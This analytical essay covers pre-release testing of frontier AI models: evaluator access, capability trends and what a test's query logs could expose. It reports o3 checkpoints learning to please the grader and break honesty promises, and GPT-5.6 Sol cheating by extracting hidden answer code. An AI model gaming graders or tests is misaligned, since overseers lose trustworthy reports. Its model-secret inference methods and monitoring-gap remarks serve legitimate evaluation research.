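Success rates rose sharply from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, but they are almost no help in comparing GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra, since both got full marks. Even a model that succeeds 80% of the time would solve 12 out of 12 in about 7% of such tests. Time and cost are more informative. GPT-6.2 Astra was nearly three times as fast, and since both models cost roughly $10 or $11 an hour, it was cheaper almost entirely because it finished sooner. Its quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

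Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the network had no security team watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. If the error helped both Astra models equally, their times would look too short, but the comparison between them would still be valid.

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, about a week before OpenAI launched it. For that week, the institute knew that the cost of this kind of attack had fallen by about 60% since GPT-6 Astra. This was useful to a government, but a rival could do little with it in a week. OpenAI itself disclosed the main finding about GPT-6 Astra before releasing the model, when it announced that preliminary tests could not rule out "Critical", the company's highest level of cyber risk.

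A breakdown by type of task can suggest which abilities a developer has been training. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra. In Irregular's FrontierCyber test, models must find unknown flaws in real software and hardware, while CyScenarioBench covers whole attacks, from planning to recovery from failed steps. The percentages below come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The last column shows how much the odds of success (successes per failure) grew.

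| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Growth in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% | 10 times |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% | 2.4 times |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% | 3.1 times |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% | 3.9 times |

Odds are a fairer measure than percentage points because the same improvement in skill moves a score near 50% much more than one near 10% or 90%. Measured in odds, the gain on Easy challenges still stands out. But neither model solved any challenge in Elite, the hardest category.

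Better programming ability, more persistence on long tasks or a larger base model could have raised the scores in this table, so they don't show that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra specifically to hack. To distinguish between these explanations, an evaluator would also need results from unrelated fields. A jump in hacking scores with no change in chemistry or translation would be much better evidence of targeted training than the hacking scores by themselves. Evaluators who test only one kind of danger can't make that comparison from their own results.

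### What the public trend already predicts

METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months. An evaluator who sees a model two months early should therefore expect its time horizon to be

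2^(2 / 3.6) ≈ 1.5

times the public one. If the best public model has a time horizon of 20 hours, the unreleased one should have about 29. Anyone who knows the trend can do this sum without seeing the model, so a measurement of 29 hours would tell a competitor very little.

If the evaluator measured 59 hours instead, the model would be one further doubling, or 3.6 months, ahead of the trend. Only that lead would be new information, since the trend already predicted the rest of the increase. A result of 20 hours would also be informative, since it would suggest that the company had stalled.

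Claude Mythos Preview was a departure of this kind. On an index that combines several cybersecurity tests, Epoch AI put it about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, compared with two to three months for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Someone who had tested the stronger version before Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 would have known about a jump that they could not have extrapolated from the trend.

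The size of the lead depends on the measure. The blog post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* used Epoch's general index, on which Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 153 in February 2026 and Mythos Preview scored about 161 in April. At the earlier rate of 15.7 points a year, that 8-point gain would have taken six months instead of two, which puts Mythos Preview about four months ahead. The title's figure of over eight months comes from multiplying two months by a 4.28-fold speed-up. That much progress at the earlier rate would have been about 11 points, more than the 8 the author read off the graph.

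The trend is also uncertain. In November 2025 AISI estimated that time horizons for cybersecurity tasks doubled every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Time horizons would grow 19% in two months at the first rate and 34% at the second, so a model that looked well ahead of the trend in November could have looked ordinary by February.

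### Two stages of o3's training

Comparing checkpoints from a single training run removes some of this guesswork, because the developer knows exactly what training took place between them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), Apollo Research and OpenAI compared checkpoints of o3 to find out whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to please the grader, the automated process that scores its work. The checkpoints came from a run that trained o3's capabilities and left out safety training.

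A model that aims to please the grader normally behaves like one that aims to do what its developer intends, because the grader usually rewards the intended behaviour. The team therefore changed what the model believed about the grader and the developer. They made two copies of each checkpoint and trained each copy further on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty and OpenAI's leadership prefers finishing the task. The team then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

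| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two beliefs grew from 16 points to 78. Each percentage comes from about 300 attempts, so the standard errors of these gaps are at most 4 points, and random variation between attempts cannot explain the change. Random variation in the extra training could matter more, but a separate set of 14 coding tests also showed the model increasingly siding with the grader as training went on.

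An evaluator limited to prompts and replies could not have run this experiment, because it requires training copies of the model. Reading the reasoning traces would have been a weak substitute. In tests designed to bring out reasoning about the grader, two checkpoints from the o3 line discussed it at almost the same rate, in 30% to 32% of transcripts.

OpenAI staff co-wrote the paper, so the company had a say in what the paper disclosed. It reveals that o3's capability training made the model more responsive to its grader, and it quotes reasoning traces, which OpenAI normally hides. It labels the two checkpoints it compares "early" and "late", which gives their order but not how much computing or time separated them. The paper appeared 15 months after o3's release, when a rival could learn little from it about OpenAI's current pace.

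Developers sometimes publish such observations. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports that early snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check and adjusted their answers to match.

### Changes that do not come from training

Two versions of a model can score differently even if training has added nothing between them. o3 gained 12 points on the private ARC puzzles when OpenAI allowed 1,024 attempts instead of 6, with no change to its weights. An evaluator who tested one checkpoint with 6 attempts and the next with 1,024 would have mistaken the effect of extra attempts for progress.

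Token budgets can also distort a comparison when some models get fewer runs at the larger budget. For The Last Ones, AISI ran some models ten times with up to 100 million tokens each. It ran others, including Claude Opus 4.5, 15 times up to 10 million tokens but only five times up to 100 million. The second group's averages beyond 10 million tokens are therefore less reliable, and small differences between the groups in that range mean little.

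Results also depend on prompts, tools and how the evaluator treats cheating. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR warned that its time-horizon measurement depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts, and that the prompts in its software could affect how often they occurred. If a new version finds more loopholes, its score can rise or fall depending on how the evaluator counts cheating.

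Safeguards can even make a more capable model look weaker than its predecessor. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests that try to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose that without safeguards GPT-5.6 Sol could complete 30% of an evaluator's hacking tasks and GPT-6 Astra could complete 60%. If each model refused those tasks at the rates OpenAI reported, GPT-5.6 Sol would complete about 12% and GPT-6 Astra about 5%.

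An evaluator can avoid this by testing each version with its safeguards off, as AISI did. Testing each version with safeguards on as well helps the evaluator estimate when the model will be released, because developers often finish the safeguards late. If ability has levelled off between two checkpoints while refusals keep rising, release is probably close. Evaluators usually don't need to infer this, because the developer tells them. OpenAI, for example, told METR that it was providing the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, along with a "railfree" version.

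### Telling kinds of update apart

Test scores show that a model has changed but not what the developer did to it. Finlayson and colleagues proposed using log-probabilities to find out. Their method relies on the fact that all of a model's outputs lie in a limited space set by its final layer, the same property researchers used to find the width of OpenAI's models in 2024.

In every possible output of the toy model with four tokens and a width of 2, twice the first log-probability equals the sum of the third and fourth. For the first prompt, the log-probabilities were −1.49, −2.49, −0.49 and −2.49, so both quantities equal −2.98.

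If the same prompt later gives −2.25, −2.25, −0.25 and −4.25, the rule still holds, since both sides equal −4.50. The final layer is probably the same as before, and something earlier has changed. If the prompt instead gives −1.55, −2.55, −0.55 and −2.05, one side is −3.10 and the other −2.60. The rule no longer holds, so the final layer has changed too.

A real model obeys tens of thousands of such rules, and checking them gives four possible results:

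| Log-probabilities | Space of possible outputs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No update |
| Changed | Same | New hidden prompt, or further training of only some layers |
| Changed | Slightly changed | A LoRA update |
| Changed | Changed | Further training of the whole model |

LoRA is a way to train a model further with fewer resources, in which the developer adds a low-rank correction to a weight matrix instead of adjusting every number freely. If the model has a width of 4,096, a rank-16 correction to the final layer leaves at least 4,080 dimensions of the output space unchanged. Outputs collected before and after the update would together span at most 4,112 dimensions, compared with up to 8,192 for two unrelated final layers. Finlayson and colleagues suggested looking for LoRA updates but left an efficient method to future work.

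They did show that the output space is very sensitive to training. They took one output from Pythia-70M, a small open model, at training step 120,000 and compared it with the output spaces of several checkpoints. The output fitted only the space of its own checkpoint, not that of the checkpoint before or after.

This sensitivity makes it easy to tell that two versions differ, but it doesn't measure progress. The space would change after a week of further training that adds one minor skill, after a run that doubles the time horizon, or with a new base model. An outsider would therefore need other evidence, such as a later training cutoff, to recognise a new base model. The test also cannot distinguish a new hidden prompt from training that leaves the final layer unchanged.

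The test also needs log-probabilities for more tokens than the model's width. Collecting these required logit bias in 2024, and most commercial interfaces no longer provide them. An evaluator who had them could use the test to check whether the developer had replaced the model during an evaluation, which sometimes happens. If the output space had changed, the evaluator would know not to combine results from before and after the switch.

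## What access government and independent evaluators are given

Evaluators publish their results much more readily than the terms on which they tested. Outsiders learn about those terms mostly from official announcements, remarks in test reports and developers' accounts. The European Commission is the exception, because a published law sets out its powers.

### The UK AI Security Institute

Leading developers have voluntarily let the UK AI Security Institute test models before release since Britain founded it in 2023, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The institute cannot compel a company to hand over a model or give it a set amount of testing time.

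Evaluators often have little time. The institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it tested GPT-6.2 Astra over four days in November 2026, about a week before launch. A short window limits how carefully testers can study the results more than how much they can collect. At the median run time, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs on the Zero Energy network would total roughly 185 hours, nearly twice the length of the test, so the institute presumably ran several at once.

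The most detailed public description of the institute's access dates from 2025, when it worked with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025), the US standards agency that houses CAISI, reported that the two had looked for security flaws in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. According to CyberScoop, they found previously unknown vulnerabilities and methods of attack.

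Anthropic said it gave the researchers early versions of its safeguards, models with protection ranging from none to full, internal documents on how the safeguards worked, and the scores its filters assigned to each request. OpenAI said it gave the UK team models without their usual refusals and let the team read the reasoning of a separate model that monitors conversations for dangerous requests.

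This access goes well beyond black-box queries, but nearly all of it concerns safeguards. A tester who can see how a filter scores each request will find the filter's gaps much faster than one who sees only refusals. But those scores are of little use for working out the model's width or training data.

The institute's testing agreements are not public, so outsiders can't tell how long it may keep transcripts, what the developer logs, or whether the developer can ask for changes to a report before publication.

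### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The US government has had formal testing agreements with AI developers since 2024. The first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, promised the US AI Safety Institute access to new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. CAISI has since replaced the institute. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and NIST disclosed that the government had renegotiated the earlier ones.

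According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, including some on unreleased models. Developers "frequently" supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Staff from other parts of government may join the tests, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments.

The last two terms could make a developer's secrets harder to protect. If several agencies take part, people outside CAISI will see the model's outputs. Classified testing could also leave the developer without a log of queries, which is one of the main protections against deliberate probing. An agency that tests a model with secret questions has good reason to keep them from the developer. NIST does not explain how a model reaches a classified system or who keeps the records.

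NIST also doesn't say how long access lasts, what evaluators may store, or whether they get reasoning traces, log-probabilities, weights or the ability to fine-tune. Evaluators could use a model without safeguards through an ordinary interface that returns only text, so the announcement is consistent with either quite shallow or very deep access.

CAISI has become harder to follow since then. By November 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the government had asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

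### The unpublished US framework

A second American arrangement comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government early access to the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models".

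The government can have such a model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to "other trusted partners", which include operators of critical infrastructure. Some news reports, such as SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026), instead describe the period as 30 days before public release. Government access can start much earlier than that. If a developer gave a model to partners on 1 March and to the public on 1 April, the government could have it from 30 January, about two months before the public.

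The order makes this access subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, so its drafters considered that government testers might leak or misuse what they learned. But the order does not specify what these requirements are, or whether "access" means an interface or a copy of the model. It also does not distinguish between stealing a model's weights and inferring facts from its replies.

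The framework should answer these questions, but the White House has kept it secret. The agencies finished it by the 1 August deadline. Two days later, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the tests as cybersecurity assessments, which is consistent with the order.

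The largest developers know more about the framework than smaller developers or the public. The White House previewed it with a selected group of companies and generally left out smaller and open-source ones, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked for the framework to be published. CBS News reported on 10 September that it was still unpublished. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government that month, but the administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

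In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. She proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards. They already have secure facilities, and restrictions on their outside work mean they don't depend on developers' money. Using them would make the results more credible. But if they also tested models, one more organisation would hold what the developer wants to protect.

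### METR and Apollo Research

Independent evaluators have no official standing, so their access depends entirely on what each developer agrees to, and deeper access can come with restrictions. For METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, OpenAI let METR read the model's reasoning traces and confirmed several facts about the model that METR could not have checked from its outputs. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and because OpenAI had shared sensitive information, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report before publication.

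An evaluator that accepts confidential information from a developer may have to let the developer request changes to its report, while one that uses only the public interface can publish whatever it likes. Readers of the first report get better evidence, but they cannot know what the developer asked the evaluator to remove.

Access also varies a lot between projects. Apollo had as little time with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the UK institute did, but in its joint research with OpenAI on o3, it could train copies of the model. Pre-release tests rarely leave time for such work.

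METR's 20 October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report relied more on documents than on queries. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

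After seeing examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the report, METR judged the company's monitoring to be weaker than the public evidence suggested. No amount of prompting, including the methods for measuring width, size or training data, could have revealed this weakness, because it was in how Anthropic monitors its models and not in what they write. Knowing where a company's monitoring fails could be very useful to someone who wants to misuse its models, but is of little use to a rival.

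More evaluators may soon get access of this kind. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. An auditor paid by the company will also be bound by the terms the company writes into the contract.

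### The European Commission

The European Commission has the strongest legal powers, though it does not routinely test models before release. Under the EU's AI Act, its AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance when the developer's documents are insufficient, or to investigate a serious risk across the EU. The Commission can request access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Each request must include a reason and a deadline. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

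The Act requires developers to keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. This documentation must include the architecture, the number of parameters, the training methods, information on the data, and the computing power used. The Commission can therefore ask for GPT-5.5's parameter count, on which outsiders' estimates differ widely, instead of inferring it from queries.

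In return, the Act sets public rules on confidentiality, which the British and American arrangements lack. Officials must protect trade secrets and source code, request only what they strictly need, secure the data, and delete it once they no longer need it.

The EU's voluntary code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Companies that sign it also commit to letting independent evaluators study models after release, with free access to reasoning traces and to the versions with the fewest safeguards. They promise not to train on these evaluators' inputs or outputs without permission, which keeps the evaluators' test questions usable.

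| | Time before release | Safeguards removed | Reasoning traces | Fine-tuning, log-probabilities or weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Days, in known cases | Yes | Those of OpenAI's safety monitor, in 2025 | Not public |
| CAISI | Not public | Frequently | Not public | Not public |
| US framework | Up to 30 days before other partners | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| METR and Apollo | Under a week for Apollo with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes, for METR with GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes, for METR with GPT-5 | Fine-tuning, in Apollo's joint research on o3 |
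| European Commission | No routine test | Can request | Can request | Can request |

### The White House request of September 2026

Voluntary access can also end for reasons unrelated to the evaluator or the developer. On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which had shown companies the draft framework in August.

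The administration had already been controlling access for months. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Earlier in the year, it had also stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

Anthropic appears to have complied with the new request. It did not give the UK institute its Mythos 5.1 model, which it offered only to "a set of U.S. organizations", and it said it was working with the government to expand access to partners at home and abroad. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, wrote that Anthropic had twice within a month declined to submit a model. OpenAI and Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, two days before Politico's report.

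Officials gave two reasons. The first was that the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before sharing the models with partners, as Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) also reported. A model that finds software flaws is useful to whoever has it first, so this was in effect a request for time to repair American systems. The second was that "they're American companies", and that the government had the same policy for every new frontier model.

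Neither reason concerns what a test might reveal about a model's design, training or schedule. The form of the request also suggests that officials were not worried about this, because British testers would have received the same access after the American review and could have made the same inferences from the replies. Waiting would have given them less time with the model before its public release, but would not have protected anything that stays secret after release. Officials may have had other, unstated reasons, and the executive order does mention protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries. But nobody quoted in these reports accused the UK institute of leaking secrets or suggested that it might.

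On 11 October, less than three weeks after the policy became public, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed it. The administration gave no public reason. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, attributes the change to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times, describes it as part of a softer American stance on international safety work. The institute's test of GPT-6.2 Astra in November shows that early access had resumed for at least one OpenAI model.

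### Whether query access is enough

Many researchers think that even a long test through an ordinary interface tells evaluators too little. Their simplest argument concerns rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 10,000 conversations. An evaluator who holds 1,000 conversations has a 90% chance of never seeing it:

(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.90

After release, a million conversations would produce about 100 cases.

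Access to log-probabilities would help evaluators find rare dangerous replies. If a dangerous reply has a 0.01% chance of appearing and always begins with a particular word, an evaluator could see that chance in the word's log-probability, about −9.2, without waiting for the model to write it. But researchers also used the log-probabilities of unlikely tokens to recover the widths of OpenAI's models in 2024. A developer who removes this access to protect a minor secret like a model's width therefore also makes rare dangers harder to find.

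*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* argues that auditors with access to a model's internal calculations can search efficiently for inputs that make it fail, instead of guessing them one at a time. They can also fine-tune the model to bring out abilities it does not normally show. Removing safeguards stops refusals but may not reveal abilities hidden for other reasons, so a version without safeguards is only a partial substitute for fine-tuning. The paper also recommends "outside-the-box" access, meaning documents, code and details of how the developer built and tested the system. METR's review illustrates why these matter.

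Charnock and colleagues warn that shallow access can lead to false negatives, where an evaluator wrongly concludes that a model lacks a dangerous ability. They accept that deeper access brings security risks but think developers can manage most of them with methods from other industries.

Developers reply that competitors want the same material as evaluators. OpenAI said it hid o1's reasoning in 2024 partly to protect its competitive advantage, and the distillation campaigns of 2026 have made that concern much more credible. However, Anthropic's accusations about these campaigns concern fraudulent customer accounts, not evaluators, so they are better evidence that reasoning traces are valuable than that showing them to a testing institute is dangerous.

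Sharing weights with evaluators is harder to justify, because a single leaked copy would give away the whole model. Geoffrey Irving, formerly the UK institute's chief scientist, told the Guardian that AI companies lack the security to stop a hostile state from stealing their models. This weakens the argument that weights are safe as long as they stay with the developer, but it also gives developers a good reason not to store copies elsewhere unless the other site is better protected than their own.

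Evaluators can do most of this deeper work without holding a copy of the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* suggests letting auditors run their tools on the developer's servers and receive only the results, or work on the developer's premises, as in the arrangement Toner described. Both options keep the weights with the developer, but they also let the developer watch the test and control the machines it runs on. An evaluator would have to trust that those machines were running the model the company planned to release.

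The access an evaluator needs also depends on what they hope to conclude. The UK institute needed only prompts, replies and a version without cyber safeguards to show that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a well-defended network, because the model did it in every run. If the model had failed every time, the institute would have needed much more access, such as the reasoning traces and a chance to fine-tune the model, before telling the government that it lacked the ability.

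## How much an ordinary pre-release test would expose

Suppose a government institute has two weeks with an unreleased model and tests it mainly for hacking skills. The institute gets the model's replies, raw reasoning traces, token counts and response times, but no log-probabilities. The developer logs every request. Whether the institute could also work out the developer's secrets depends partly on how many requests it sends.

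### The size of a real test

Research evaluations are often fairly small. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000 and used 2.5 billion tokens, or roughly 280 million per model. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent on eight of those benchmarks at about $800.

Government tests of hacking skills can be much larger, because a model may work on one task for hours. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the UK's AISI gave models an average of five runs at each of its harder tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run. It allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt at The Last Ones, its simulated network attack. AISI's *More compute, more capability* covers 78 of its hacking tasks. Under these limits, five runs at each of the 78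 tasks and ten attempts at The Last Ones would use at most 20.5 billion tokens.

For several of the methods, the number of requests matters more than the number of tokens. Agents send long requests because they usually repeat the history of the task at every step. In *Toward Agentic Robotics* (2026), a study of agents that control robots, 671,571 logged requests used 35.8 billion tokens, or about 53,000 each. At that rate, the institute's test would involve about 385,000 requests. A 50-million-token run would take just under 1,000 requests, close to the 1,000-turn limit that the testing company Irregular used in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*.

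The test comes to about 20 billion tokens and 400,000 requests. This is a high estimate, since AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and just under $60 at most, which suggests that many ended early. Resending earlier text is also cheap. OpenAI charges $8 per million input tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, but only $0.40 when its servers have the text cached (Willison, 2026, *99 posts tagged “llm-pricing”*). But tests are growing, and AISI reports that a recent model used up to a billion tokens on an Epoch AI test that involves rebuilding existing software.

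### What the institute could learn

| Secret | Is the access enough? | Requests needed (whole test: 400,000) | Learned without trying? | Obvious in the logs? | When it becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width and depth | No, except for a rough estimate of their product | 5 billion for width (with log-probabilities), 2,400 for timing | No | Yes | Often never |
| Parameter count | Yes, roughly | 200 to 1,400 | No | No | Often never, but customers can make the same estimate |
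| Change of tokenizer | Yes | One or two | Yes | No | At release |
| Tokenizer vocabulary | Largely | About 277,000 | No | Yes | Customers can recover it after release |
| Training cutoff | Yes | A few hundred | Often, roughly | No | Usually at release |
| Material for distillation | Yes | None extra | Yes | No | Replies at release, raw traces usually never |
| Rate of progress | Only one new data point | None extra | Yes | No | Usually within weeks of release |

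An ordinary pre-release test could not reveal the model's width. NightVision, the method Ellis and colleagues developed, needs log-probabilities and at least 5 billion requests, 12,500 times as many as the whole test uses.

The timing stage needs only 10 million tokens, and raw reasoning traces would make it easier. If the interface streams the trace as the model writes it, the first token arrives as soon as the model has processed the prompt, with no hidden reasoning in between. The institute would still need a reference model on similar servers.

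A tester could roughly estimate the parameter count using less than 0.01% of the test's tokens, even if the model wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning for each of Li's 1,400 questions. But the estimate could easily be off by a factor of three. Nikolić's method, which uses famous texts, would be harder to fit into the test because it takes 123,000 requests.

The institute could also use Li's questions to test whether the new model shares a base with an older one. If both models give the same wrong founding year for an obscure college, they may have inherited the error from the same weights. Li measured how often pairs of models made the same mistakes on rare facts, and concluded that OpenAI had retrained the model at each step from GPT-5 through the later 5.x releases. Others have inferred from recall plots that GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 share a base. Li's measurements don't settle the disagreement, because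 long further training might also replace old mistakes with new ones.

Recovering most of the tokenizer's vocabulary, as the ctoc project did for Claude, would take about 70% as many requests as the whole test. The institute might notice the training cutoff by accident, for example if a model trying to break into a server mentions a software flaw that became public in a particular month.

The test record is the most valuable thing the institute would hold. Its 400,000 exchanges would be more than twice as many as Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, and about 3% of the number it attributed to MiniMax. Most of the 20 billion tokens would be earlier text repeated in later requests. If the model wrote 500 new tokens per request, the record would contain 200 million tokens of the model's own text, all about hacking.

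Results from one version would reveal little about the developer's rate of progress, and a rival could easily misread them. In AISI's hacking tests, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the leading models' time horizon at an 80% success rate from roughly 2 hours to 14. A rival who compared a new result at the higher limit with an old one at the lower limit could mistake the effect of the extra tokens for a sevenfold improvement in the developer's models.

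### What the developer's logs would show

Query logs are most useful for detecting the methods that are already hardest to carry out. NightVision, for example, repeats strings of random characters up to a million times each. Tokenizer checks are also easy to spot, because they contain only a few tokens, while an ordinary request in this test contains about 50,000.

A short quiz would be much harder to notice. Two hundred factual questions would make up one request in 2,000 and would look like an ordinary test of general knowledge. The developer could ask the institute to list its test sets in advance, but the institute may want to keep them secret so that nobody can train a model to pass them.

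Logs also don't record what the institute does with the replies afterwards. Staff could estimate a model's training cutoff from saved transcripts, or compare response times across models, without sending another request. Only rules on who may use the records, and for how long, can limit such analysis.

### Changing the access

Adding log-probabilities would expose less than developers might fear. If the interface reported only the chosen token's log-probability, NightVision would need over 4,000 requests a second for the full two weeks. If the interface also accepted logit biases, the 2024 attack would become possible, but it needed about 40 million requests for GPT-3.5, 100 times as many as the whole test, and would need more for a wider model.

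Removing the reasoning traces would greatly reduce the lasting exposure, because the remaining record would be mostly actions and answers that customers can also collect after release. It would do almost nothing to protect the parameter count, tokenizer or training cutoff. The institute would also lose its best evidence of why a model failed a task.

Testing three checkpoints would reveal more about the developer's pace, but only if the institute tested each one thoroughly. Suppose it ran each checkpoint 390 times and the success rates were 40%, 55% and 70%. If the runs were independent, the difference between the two successive gains would have a standard error of 6 points, so the institute could detect a change of pace only if the gains differed by about 12 points. If it divided 390 runs among the three checkpoints instead, the gains would have to differ by about 21 points.

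The tasks must also be hard enough to show differences between the checkpoints. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six longest tasks in the institute's main set, so a better checkpoint could not have improved on that result. Checkpoint results can stay secret indefinitely because customers never get the intermediate versions, but the institute published its results for two versions of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones.

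If the institute ran the model in a sealed facility, the developer could not log the queries. If the institute held a copy of the weights, it could read the width, depth and parameter count directly from the files. If it had only a sealed machine with the same restricted interface, it still could not determine the width, but it could recover much of the vocabulary without the developer noticing.

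Recording only the number and length of requests would restore some of the protection. It would reveal billions of NightVision requests or hundreds of thousands of tiny tokenizer checks without disclosing any test questions. It would not expose a 200-question quiz, but someone reading the full logs might miss that too.

### Unreleased models under code names

Once a model is on sale, any customer can run the quizzes and the tokenizer checks. Developers sometimes allow this earlier by offering an unreleased model to the public under a code name.

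In April 2024, a model called gpt2-chatbot appeared on LMSYS Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. In *My notes on gpt2-chatbot*, Willison (2024) describes asking it about himself and about past speakers at a software conference. It made up less and gave more specific details than earlier models, so he suspected it had more knowledge built in. The Decoder's *Is OpenAI testing GPT-4.5?* reported that the model's performance and clues about its tokenizer pointed to OpenAI.

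An error message from the software around the model confirmed that OpenAI was the developer. Willison (2024), in *gpt2-chatbot confirmed as OpenAI*, reported that the message, which was about too many requests, had exposed details of OpenAI's platform. OpenAI released the model that May as GPT-4o, so the guesses had been right about the developer but wrong about the name.

A year later, OpenAI tested GPT-4.1 under the code name Quasar Alpha. OpenRouter offered the model free to all users on 3 April and warned them that it would log every prompt and reply for itself and the developer (*“Stealth” model*, 2025). Kilo's *Quasar Alpha* reported that the model labelled its tool calls in OpenAI's format and accepted a "name" field that only OpenAI and xAI supported. On 14 April, OpenRouter's *Quasar Alpha and Optimus Alpha Reveal* (2025) confirmed that both code names had been used to test GPT-4.1.

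Such tests had become common by 2026, especially among Chinese developers. OpenRouter's *Stealth* identifies Space Bunny Alpha as MiniMax M3.1 Flash, and SiliconANGLE reports that Z.ai previewed GLM-5 as Pony Alpha.

A model's training cutoff can mislead people about who made it, as happened with Hunter Alpha. The model appeared on 11 March 2026. When Reuters queried it, it gave May 2025 as its training cutoff, the same date that DeepSeek's chatbot gave. Many people took it for a DeepSeek model. Eight days after it appeared, Xiaomi claimed it as an early version of MiMo-V2-Pro, according to the news digest Mentat. By then, users had run about 160 billion tokens through it, eight times the volume of the institute's entire test.

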